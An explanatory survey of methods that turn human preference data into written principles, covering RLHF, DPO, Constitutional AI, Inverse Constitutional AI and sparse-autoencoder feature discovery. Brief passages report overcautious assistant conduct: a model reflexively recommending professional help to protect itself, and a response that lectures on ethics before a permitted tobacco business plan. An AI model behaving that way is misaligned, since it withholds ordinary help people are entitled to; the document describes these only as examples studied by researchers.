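# Extracting written principles from preference data with language models

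## Preference data, constitutions and the idea of deriving one from the other

Extracting principles from preference data means having a language model write a short list of rules that would lead to the same choices people made between AI responses. Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these choices for training, typically without recording the reasons for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of the task, which it treats as compressing the whole dataset into a few sentences. A separate, older line of research learns logical rules from cases that ethicists have judged. Both raise the question of whether the rules match what the people making the choices cared about, and the newer work also has to show that the rules help in training models.

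### From a choice to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a human rater chose. In an invented example, the prompt is "My bread did not rise. What went wrong?" One response is "Your yeast was probably dead." The other is "Your yeast was probably dead. Stir some into warm water with a little sugar, and if it has not foamed after ten minutes, buy a new packet." The rater chooses the second, longer response, and the dataset stores the prompt, both responses and that choice as one row.

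The usual way to train on such rows is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have raters choose, and fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model:

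$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to where it started. Without it, the language model can drift into text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

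Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best possible outcome of the last phase has a known formula. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the ideal trained model $\pi$ multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

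$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model's own probabilities, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

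$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

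Neither route produces reasons that a person could read. Whatever the bread rater liked about the second response ends up spread across the numerical weights of a network. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that the choices do not fully determine the scores, because adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice the same.

### Constitutional AI and the people who write the rules

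In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic start with written rules and produce judgments from them. They replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful output, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, the critique mentions privacy and the law, and the revision advises against the hacking. The model repeats the critique and revision, each time with a principle drawn at random, and the researchers then fine-tune a model on the final revisions.

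The second stage creates preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle, in a multiple-choice format. The rows have the same format as the bread example, except that no human rater made the choice. Bai and colleagues combine them with human choices about helpfulness, fit a reward model to the combined data and use it for reinforcement learning. They had some evidence that a model could make these choices. On 438 comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, large language models that reasoned step by step approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

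Part of Bai and colleagues' motive was transparency. They argued that publishing preference labels does little to reveal what a model learns from them, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". Extracting principles from the labels depends on language models now being able to write that summary. Bai and colleagues also acknowledged that they had chosen their own ten principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they wanted a wider group of people to redo them.

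Employees still do most of the writing. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, that explains the company's reasons. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Claude still uses the document to produce preference data by ranking possible responses, among other things, and Anthropic can train later models on the rankings. To defend the change of style, Anthropic argues that a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, may come to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. This argument is a problem for extraction, which usually produces a list of bare rules such as "select the more polite response", much like the format Anthropic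 abandoned.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which more people have a hand in writing. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The broadcaster CNA, in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Some of the Spec's examples are in effect preference pairs that also give the reason for the preference, which ordinary preference data lack. In one, a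 user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the other opens with ethical questions, which OpenAI marks as a violation because it insists on an ethical justification for the company.

Outsiders have mostly had an advisory role. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), gave the public a more direct role. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on the collective governance of technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast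 38,252 votes. After moderation cut the statements to 275, the organisers merged duplicates and kept those with enough support in both of the opinion groups that the voting software had identified. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that this produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts and values, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each and found no significant difference in mathematics, language understanding, helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution did show less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. The comparison may understate how much the constitutions matter, because Anthropic used the same training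 prompts for both models. It later called this a likely mistake, since some of the public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The organisers also had to rewrite participants' statements, such as "The AI should not do X", by hand as instructions for choosing between responses. A more fundamental problem is that participants stated rules in the abstract. Someone who endorses brevity in a survey may still pick the longer of two answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises the corresponding concern about choices, that it is unclear what criteria raters use and how their expressed judgments relate to their actual preferences. Deriving rules from choices is one way to investigate this.

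### What extracted rules could be for

The most immediate use of an extracted constitution, a list of principles that comes from data rather than from its makers, is auditing. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct text over truthful text. A model trained on such choices can pick up the same bias, and a leaderboard built on them will rank the wrong models highest. Earlier methods for finding biases mostly required specially collected data or measured only easily counted features, such as length. An extracted constitution could list a principle such as "select the more assertive response", so that people could see it and object.

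That person could then correct the data by deleting or reversing the principle and having a language model relabel the pairs with the edited list. A reward model can't be edited this way because it doesn't contain written principles. But the edit may have less effect than it seems to. If someone deletes "select the longer response" but keeps "select the more thorough response", most of the preference for length will probably remain.

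A third attraction is cheaper labelling. Raters label a small sample, a language model extracts rules from their labels, and the same model or another one uses those rules to label new pairs without paid raters. However, a mistaken rule affects every new label.

A short list of principles can also describe the preferences of one person or one group. Findeis and colleagues try this with individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and with PRISM, a dataset with raters from diverse demographic groups. Conitzer and colleagues explain that pooling different people's choices to fit a single reward model is a problem because it amounts to a vote under rules that nobody has examined. Separate lists would at least show where people disagree.

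### Precursors and parallel work

The technique is older than its application to preference data. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had a language model propose descriptions of how two sets of texts differ, based on samples from each, and then checked the descriptions against more samples. Applying this method to chosen and rejected responses would accomplish most of extraction. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that turns a user's praise, criticism or rewrite of a chatbot's reply into a principle for the chatbot's instructions.

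Several groups worked on related problems in 2024. Timothy Kostolansky wrote a master's thesis at MIT that is also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Dunlap and colleagues, in *VibeCheck*, looked for traits of style and tone that distinguish two models and predict which one users prefer. Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?*, helped developers find evaluation criteria that agree with their own grades, and observed that people revise their criteria as they grade. This observation is uncomfortable for the field because it suggests that raters' reasons may not be settled before they start choosing.

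### Faithful to the labels, faithful to the reasons

An extracted constitution is faithful to labels if it reproduces the recorded choices. The standard measure is reconstruction accuracy, the share of pairs on which an executor applying the constitution picks the response the rater chose. The executor can be a language model or an explicit rule such as majority vote. Researchers should measure accuracy on pairs that were not used to find the principles, since a rule can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Random guessing gives 50%. A tougher baseline is the default judge, a language model that picks the better response without a constitution. If the default judge already agrees with the raters on 80% of pairs, a constitution that also reaches 80% has not improved the predictions, though it may still be useful as a description of the raters' preferences.

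Faithfulness to reasons is a stronger property. It requires the principles to state the considerations that moved the raters. The bread example shows how the two come apart:

- Rater's reason: the second response explains how to test the yeast.
- Extracted principle: select the longer response.

The principle gets this pair right. Because practical advice tends to make an answer longer, the principle may get most other pairs right too, including the held-out test pairs, which come from the same raters and models. The error would show only in pairs where the shorter answer gives the practical advice, such as a rambling history of baking against a single sentence about warm water and sugar, and a dataset may contain few of these. The difference between length and advice hardly matters for labelling more data of the same kind. But an auditor would wrongly conclude that raters like long answers,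 and anyone who trained a model on the principle would get one that pads its answers.

OpenAI has tried a version of both tests. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. These rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would address the biggest gaps. In one procedure, a model proposed changes and kept those that raised agreement with the rankings, which is a test against labels. In the other, a researcher drafted changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written justifications supported them, contradicted them or were irrelevant to them. This is closer to a test against reasons, although a written justification may leave out what moved the person.

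Unlike the automated procedure, the researcher's procedure showed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but it was much harder to scale. OpenAI added improvements based on this public input to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It had not taken its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledged that its interpretation might not match what they had meant.

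## How Inverse Constitutional AI turns comparisons into principles

Inverse Constitutional AI takes a set of preference pairs and returns a short, ranked list of principles. Findeis and colleagues define what the best possible list would be and then give a five-step procedure for finding a good one.

### The formal problem

In their notation, the task is to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\;\big\{\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c|\le n\big\}$$

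Here $c$ is a candidate constitution and $|c|$ is the number of principles in it, which can be at most $n$ ("s.t." means "subject to"). The term $p_o$ stands for the raters' recorded choices on a set of preference pairs, and $p_M(c)$ stands for the choices a language model $M$ makes on the same pairs with $c$ in its prompt. Agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The $\arg\max$ picks the constitution with the highest agreement.

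The limit $n$ keeps the list short enough to read, but it does not prevent overfitting. Sixty-five recorded choices contain 65 bits of information, while a ten-word rule takes several hundred bits as plain text. A few rules therefore have more than enough capacity to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

Because $M$ appears in the formula, the answer depends on which model applies the rules. $M$ also has preferences from training, and even irrelevant rules can score well if those preferences match the raters'. Henneking and Beger (2025) tested this in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* with rules such as preferring cats over dogs. They used 500 test pairs from an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the less harmful response. The model matched the raters on 56.6% of pairs with the irrelevant rules and on 60.65% with a constitution from the original algorithm, so the content of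 the extracted rules added only about four percentage points.

Each pair adds one match or one mismatch to the formula, whether the choice was between two poems or two answers about medicine. The formula leaves out the raters' reasons, so even a perfect solution would show only that the constitution is faithful to the labels.

### The five steps

Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so Findeis and colleagues have a language model suggest principles and then test the suggestions.

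In the first step, a language model called the discoverer proposes candidate principles. It receives one pair of responses at a time, along with the rater's choice. Its prompt asks why the rater might have made that choice and requests several rules of at most ten words each, all beginning "Select the response that". By default, the discoverer gets two such prompts for each pair. One is neutral, and the other adds that the selection was meant to find bad responses and asks for rules that name a bad trait. That stated purpose is false for most datasets, but the second prompt helps because GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled to produce both positive and negative rules from a single prompt. A model asked only why someone liked a response may never suggest that it was "overly verbose". For individual users of Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues used a single different prompt, which asks for narrow rules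 of the form "select x over y if z".

In the pair about bread that did not rise, the rater chose the longer response because it explained how to test the yeast. The discoverer might propose "select the longer response", "select the response that offers a practical test" and, from the negative prompt, "select the response that is wordy". All three fit the pair, but the pair doesn't show that the second is the rater's reason.

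The second step is **clustering**, which groups similar rules because hundreds of separate requests produce many near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings are close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the rules into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each rule to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

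In the third step, sampling, the algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster and discards the others. This saves money because testing is the expensive part. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) reduced 400 candidates to 100 this way. Each run took about 100 model calls to propose principles and about 10,000 to test them. But sampling can discard a good principle before it is tested, so Findeis and colleagues warn against setting $k$ too low. A higher $k$ lets more near-duplicates through.

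Henneking and Beger criticise these early steps because the later ones only select rules and never rewrite them. Their test runs often produced rules tied to a single conversation, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to encourage more general rules and chose the rule closest to the centre of each cluster instead of drawing one at random. These changes raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.8% on pairs whose responses had clearly different quality ratings. A second version, which grouped similar pairs and showed the discoverer three at a time, reached 76.2%. On the harmlessness data, both versions stayed within 0.1 points of the original 60.65%. Better candidate rules seem to help when the two responses differ clearly, but responses in the harmlessness data often differ only subtly.

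In step 4, the algorithm tests the candidate principles. The annotator model, a language model that applies the principles to each pair, does not see the rater's choice. For each principle separately, it votes for the first response, votes for the second, or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm compares the votes with the raters' choices and counts the correct votes, the incorrect votes and the pairs marked not relevant. Coverage, which Findeis and colleagues call relevance, is the share of pairs on which the model votes for either response. Principle accuracy is the share of those votes that match the rater's choice.

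To save money, the annotator model judges many principles in a single request. Its answer on one principle could influence the next, although Findeis and colleagues expect this to matter less for comparisons than for numerical ratings. They also instruct the model to vote on every principle "even if you are unsure", which probably raises coverage. Newer versions of their published code make about three times as many model calls by default to get better votes.

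In step 5, the algorithm filters and ranks the principles. It removes those that do not improve reconstruction and those whose coverage is below a threshold, 10% by default. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. For more variety, it can optionally cluster the leading principles again and keep only the best from each cluster.

Findeis and colleagues chose $n=5$ principles after an experiment on 30 synthetic pairs they had built from three known rules. Average agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would have been enough if the algorithm had found each rule exactly once, but it often didn't. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 14 points at three principles and 8 at five.

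### Applying the finished constitution

The executor is a language model that receives the whole list and two responses, and answers only with its choice. Its prompt requires it to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they do not. Findeis and colleagues nevertheless rely on the model to fill gaps in the list with what it has learned about human preferences. To avoid this when they compare individual users or demographic groups, they explicitly tell the model not to follow its own opinion.

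The executor receives the principles in order of their scores, but not the scores, and its prompt has no instructions for handling conflicts between principles. If "select the more detailed response" favours one answer and "select the more formal response" favours the other, the executor has to choose an answer without knowing how much better one principle did in testing. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They suggest that fitting a regression model to weigh the principles would be a promising extension.

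### A worked example of the score

Suppose 100 preference pairs have produced three candidates, with these invented results:

| Principle | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: select the more detailed response | 48 | 22 | 30 | +26 | first place |
| B: select the more formal response | 30 | 28 | 42 | +2 | second place |
| C: select the response that warns against mixing two medicines | 9 | 0 | 91 | +9 | fails the 10% threshold |

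Principle A has a coverage of 70% and an accuracy of about 69%. In general, a principle with coverage $q$ and accuracy $a$ on $N$ pairs has $Nqa$ correct votes and $Nq(1-a)$ incorrect ones, so its score is

$$Nqa - Nq(1-a) = Nq(2a-1)$$

The term $2a-1$ is 0 for a principle that is right half the time and 1 for one that is always right. When guessing would succeed half the time, it equals kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a later toolkit that can use Inverse Constitutional AI to propose personality traits to test. The toolkit uses a metric based on kappa to measure how strongly the data favour each trait.

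Multiplying by coverage favours broad principles. On 100 pairs, a principle that applies to every pair and is right 60% of the time scores +20, while one that applies to only 15 pairs and is always right scores +15. This makes sense if the goal is to reproduce as many choices as possible.

The treatment of principles B and C is harder to defend. B got 30 out of 58 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 45% of the time, so there is almost no evidence that formality matters to these raters, yet B still enters the constitution if there is room. C was right every time, which would happen by chance only once in 512 attempts, but the threshold excludes it. Without the threshold, C would have ranked ahead of B.

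The threshold is still useful, because an algorithm that tests many narrow candidates will find some with perfect records by luck. If 100 worthless principles each covered nine pairs, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 18%. The problem appears in Clifford and colleagues' experiments on real data, which used a selection procedure with no coverage threshold. In 16 of their 18 combinations of dataset and model, at least half of the selected principles covered less than 10% of the training pairs. In one of these, the median principle applied to about two of 520 training pairs. The selected principles had an average accuracy of 88% on the training data, but only 59% on new pairs.

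### How a rare concern disappears

In the example, every rater who saw a warning about a dangerous combination of medicines preferred the response that included it. The finished constitution lists a preference for detail and a doubtful one for formality, but it omits the preference for such warnings, which has the most serious consequences.

More data would not fix this, because the threshold is a share of the dataset. With 10,000 pairs, principle C would cover 900, and the default setting would still exclude it even though a perfect record on 900 pairs could not be luck. Lowering the threshold would help only partly. ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' refined version, sets the minimum coverage at 2% or 4%, which would let C through to the ranking. But on 100 pairs C can score at most +9, so five broad principles with scores of +10 or more would still keep it out of a five-principle constitution.

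The concern can also disappear earlier. The discoverer might describe the nine pairs differently, naming a particular medicine for each. Clustering might group the warning with other rules about health, and the random draw might then pick one of those rules instead.

Reconstruction accuracy is a poor way to detect such omissions. If the executor got all nine medical pairs wrong, accuracy would fall by only nine points. If it had already learned in training to prefer the warning, accuracy would not fall at all, and the constitution would look complete. The danger is greater when someone relies on the written list, for instance to train another model. On a medical question, principle A could favour a detailed answer without a warning over a short answer with one.

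Findeis and colleagues recognise this limitation. They found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, such as those about gender or minorities, and suggest that this is probably due to limited data and the focus on broadly applicable principles. Because such biases often affect only small parts of a dataset, they warn that a constitution with no biased principles doesn't prove the data is unbiased. When they searched for biases, they tested 400 candidate principles and picked out suspicious ones by hand, including some that were irrelevant to the vast majority of pairs. Other users can do the same, since the software saves the candidates, clusters and votes from every run. An auditor looking for rare but serious concerns should read those files as well as the constitution.

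### Which steps matter

To find out what each part of the algorithm contributes, Findeis and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time. They used four datasets:

- "Orthogonal" has 30 synthetic pairs built from rules that have nothing to do with quality, such as preferring lemon ice cream to raspberry.
- "Aligned" has 30 synthetic pairs in which the truthful, helpful or polite response wins.
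- "Unaligned" has the same pairs as "Aligned" with every choice reversed.
- "AlpacaEval unaligned" has human choices between AI responses, also reversed.

The first three experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and measured agreement on the same pairs that had produced the constitution. The AlpacaEval experiment used GPT-4o and separate test pairs. The figures are average agreement in percent over six runs, with standard deviations:

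| Version | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 86.7 ± 8.4 | 92.2 ± 6.9 | 84.4 ± 9.8 | 66.4 ± 7.7 |
| Single neutral prompt | 82.2 ± 4.6 | 89.4 ± 11.6 | 62.8 ± 31.0 | 65.9 ± 2.8 |
| Five pairs per prompt | 83.3 ± 11.2 | 98.3 ± 4.1 | 69.4 ± 19.8 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |
| No deduplication | 80.0 ± 17.0 | 93.9 ± 8.8 | 83.9 ± 8.3 | 70.0 ± 2.9 |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7 ± 13.6 | 69.4 ± 30.9 | 31.1 ± 18.3 | 40.8 ± 11.3 |

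Removing testing and filtering reduced agreement by far the most, by between 23 and 53 points. The constitution was then a random selection from the clustered candidates. On both reversed datasets, agreement fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. A default judge, a model with no constitution, agrees with none of the choices in the unaligned synthetic data and with 27% in the reversed AlpacaEval data. The untested principles moved the executor only part of the way from its own preferences towards those in the data.

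The discoverer's guesses are evidently unreliable until they have been filtered by voting. This limits how well the principles can capture people's reasons, because the discoverer is the only part of the algorithm that proposes explanations for choices. The voting step only checks whether those guesses match the labels. Findeis and colleagues emphasise that a constitution should not be taken as a reconstruction of a person's actual reasoning, and their software displays a warning to this effect whenever it generates a constitution.

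Deduplication had mixed effects. Without it, agreement fell by 6.7 points on the orthogonal data and by 0.5 on the unaligned data, but rose by 1.7 on the aligned data and by 3.6 on AlpacaEval. (The paper's discussion reverses the directions shown in its table for the orthogonal and aligned data.) The runs varied enough that all four differences could be noise. Findeis and colleagues suspect that repeating a principle helps when it goes against the model's preferences, as in the reversed AlpacaEval data. They still recommend deduplication in most cases because it makes testing cheaper and the list easier to read.

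The changes to the first step also gave uneven results. Using a single neutral prompt made little difference except on the unaligned synthetic data, where average agreement dropped by almost 22 points. Negative rules matter most there, because the preferred answers in that data are rude and unhelpful. Showing the discoverer five pairs at once helped on two datasets and hurt on two, and Findeis and colleagues suggest combining both approaches.

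### A new form of rule learning

The approach is much older than language models. Researchers in rule learning, a branch of machine learning, have long had programs generate candidate rules and count how many data points satisfy each one, which is called the rule's support. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work that applied this to preferences. A classical system would build rules from a fixed set of measurable features and check each one exactly. One such rule might be "if one response has over 200 words and contains a list, prefer it".

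Classical systems often require a minimum level of support, much like the 10% threshold, both to protect against flukes and to save a lot of computation. Adding a condition to a rule can't increase the number of data points that satisfy it, so a program can skip every longer version of a rare rule. Inverse Constitutional AI applies its threshold after the annotator model has voted on every pair, so the threshold only protects against flukes and doesn't reduce testing.

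Inverse Constitutional AI also differs from many classical programs in that it scores each principle separately on the whole dataset. Those programs set aside the examples that one rule explains before looking for the next, so each new rule has to explain something the earlier ones missed. Suppose a reworded version of principle A scores +24 and makes the same 22 mistakes. Another principle applies only to those 22 pairs and gets 18 of them right, for a score of +14. The reworded version ranks higher, although the other principle would add far more to the list.

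Clifford and colleagues found this repetition in their own results. In one list of ten principles chosen by the default score, four favored some form of detail, including "more descriptive and elaborate" responses and "more detailed actionable steps". They compared the default score with a greedy method that builds the list by repeatedly adding the principle that most improves the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. The greedy lists were more varied, and a majority vote over them was right on 70.5% of training pairs, compared with 66.8% for the default. The advantage disappeared on new pairs, where the greedy method scored 61.5% and the default 62.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Repetition therefore reduces accuracy little, but it leaves less room for other principles in a list meant to show readers what the raters cared about.

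Inverse Constitutional AI differs most from classical rule learning in that it writes its rules in ordinary language. The method can propose a principle such as "select the response that avoids abrupt or incomplete endings" without anyone first defining an abrupt ending, and a person with no technical training can read and edit it. The drawback is that such principles are open to interpretation. Two language models may disagree on which response is more helpful, a problem that doesn't arise when programs check whether a response has more than 200 words.

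## Discovering measurable features first and naming them afterwards

Inverse Constitutional AI starts with a language model's written guesses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first finds measurable features on which paired responses tend to differ across a whole dataset, then has a language model name each feature, and only then checks which features are associated with the raters' choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) still starts with reasons that a language model writes, but it ties each named quality to a measurable direction and lets people correct what the system infers about them. Both 2026 methods estimate a weight for each feature, producing a list of weighted principles.

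### Finding the differences with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues use an embedding model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers. For each preference pair, they subtract one response's numbers from the other's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but a person can't interpret any of the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list in a more readable form. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. That would be trivial if the input could pass straight through, so a sparse autoencoder lets only a few numbers in its middle layer differ from zero for any one input. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, write a common version as

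$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the input and $b$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ converts the input into $M$ feature values, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the input from the remaining values. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

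Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of embeddings, and the rebuilt input is a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Suppose the network rebuilds the difference between the two answers about bread as 0.8 times direction 5 plus 0.5 times direction 12. Because the network can use only a few directions for each pair, it does best if direction 5 is also useful for thousands of other pairs. Directions like this often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as giving the user steps to follow, although the training doesn't require it.

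Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to study the internal activity of language models, which may need tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that 32 were enough to describe the differences between responses, with about four active in each pair. Using more did not improve predictions of the raters' choices, but it did produce more distinct features. On Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters choose among four responses written to express diverse values, 24 of 32 features were distinct, and 72 of 128. The length of the final list therefore depends partly on how many features the analyst chooses to use.

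They also allowed feature values to be negative. A positive value means that the first response has more of some quality, and a negative value means that the second has more. The usual design discards negative values, and in their tests it wasted features by learning the same quality twice, once for each response.

Unlike the discoverer in Inverse Constitutional AI, the autoencoder never sees which response the rater chose, so its features describe only the responses.

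### Giving the features names

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues take five pairs from the top 5% of its values and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate names, then test each candidate on 300 other pairs where the feature is active. For each pair, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judges whether the name applies more to the first response, more to the second, or to neither. A name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest fidelity and exclude features whose best name has no statistically significant correlation.

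The autoencoder makes naming easier. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features got a name that passed. When Movva and colleagues applied the same naming procedure to the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, only 12.7 did. For principal components, the directions that capture as much of the variation as possible, the figure was 4.9.

But a name can pass the test with a correlation of only about 0.18, given 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. At that level, the judge's verdicts account for around 3% of the variation in the feature's values. Average fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge has only three possible verdicts while the feature varies continuously. Still, many of the names are loose descriptions, and Movva and colleagues advise users to treat them as a starting point and to read pairs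 with a range of feature values.

### What a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer

The features alone show what a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair are polite, the choices don't show whether raters value politeness. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs *measurable preferences*, and those that predict the choices *expressed preferences*.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and its features are mostly about style, tone and whether the model engages with a question about abortion or religion. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and its features are more about content, such as luxury, social justice or environmental concerns. A developer who wants to know what people think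 about those subjects would learn little from PRISM, however many raters took part. This analysis needs no labels, so the developer could discover that limitation before paying raters.

To find expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, both standardised. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference written as a weighted sum. The weight $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen when length is held constant. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.65, which raises an even chance to 62%.

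Including $\ell$ partly addresses the problem in the bread example, where "select the longer response" could stand in for the rater's real reason. If the dataset has enough pairs in which the longer response isn't the one with more practical advice, the regression can estimate a separate weight for each quality. However, it can separate a feature only from the qualities that analysts include in the equation. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them.

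The two kinds of preference can differ a lot in number. On Chatbot Arena, only seven of the 22 features with an acceptable name predicted the choices. On Community Alignment, 29 of 31 did, but that dataset is also the largest, and more data makes weak effects easier to detect.

Rare subjects can get their own features. One PRISM feature, active in only 2% of pairs, marks responses that lack substantive information about Israel and Palestine, and it lowers a response's chance of winning by 18 percentage points. Another, active in 4%, marks substantive answers to questions about abortion and raises the chance by 11 points. The default 10% coverage threshold in Inverse Constitutional AI would probably have excluded both. An autoencoder can still miss a rare concern, because it assigns features to whatever most helps it reconstruct the embeddings, and a warning about two medicines may barely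 change an embedding.

### How much predictive power the features keep

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model they trained on the same choices. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

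| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing that the features keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

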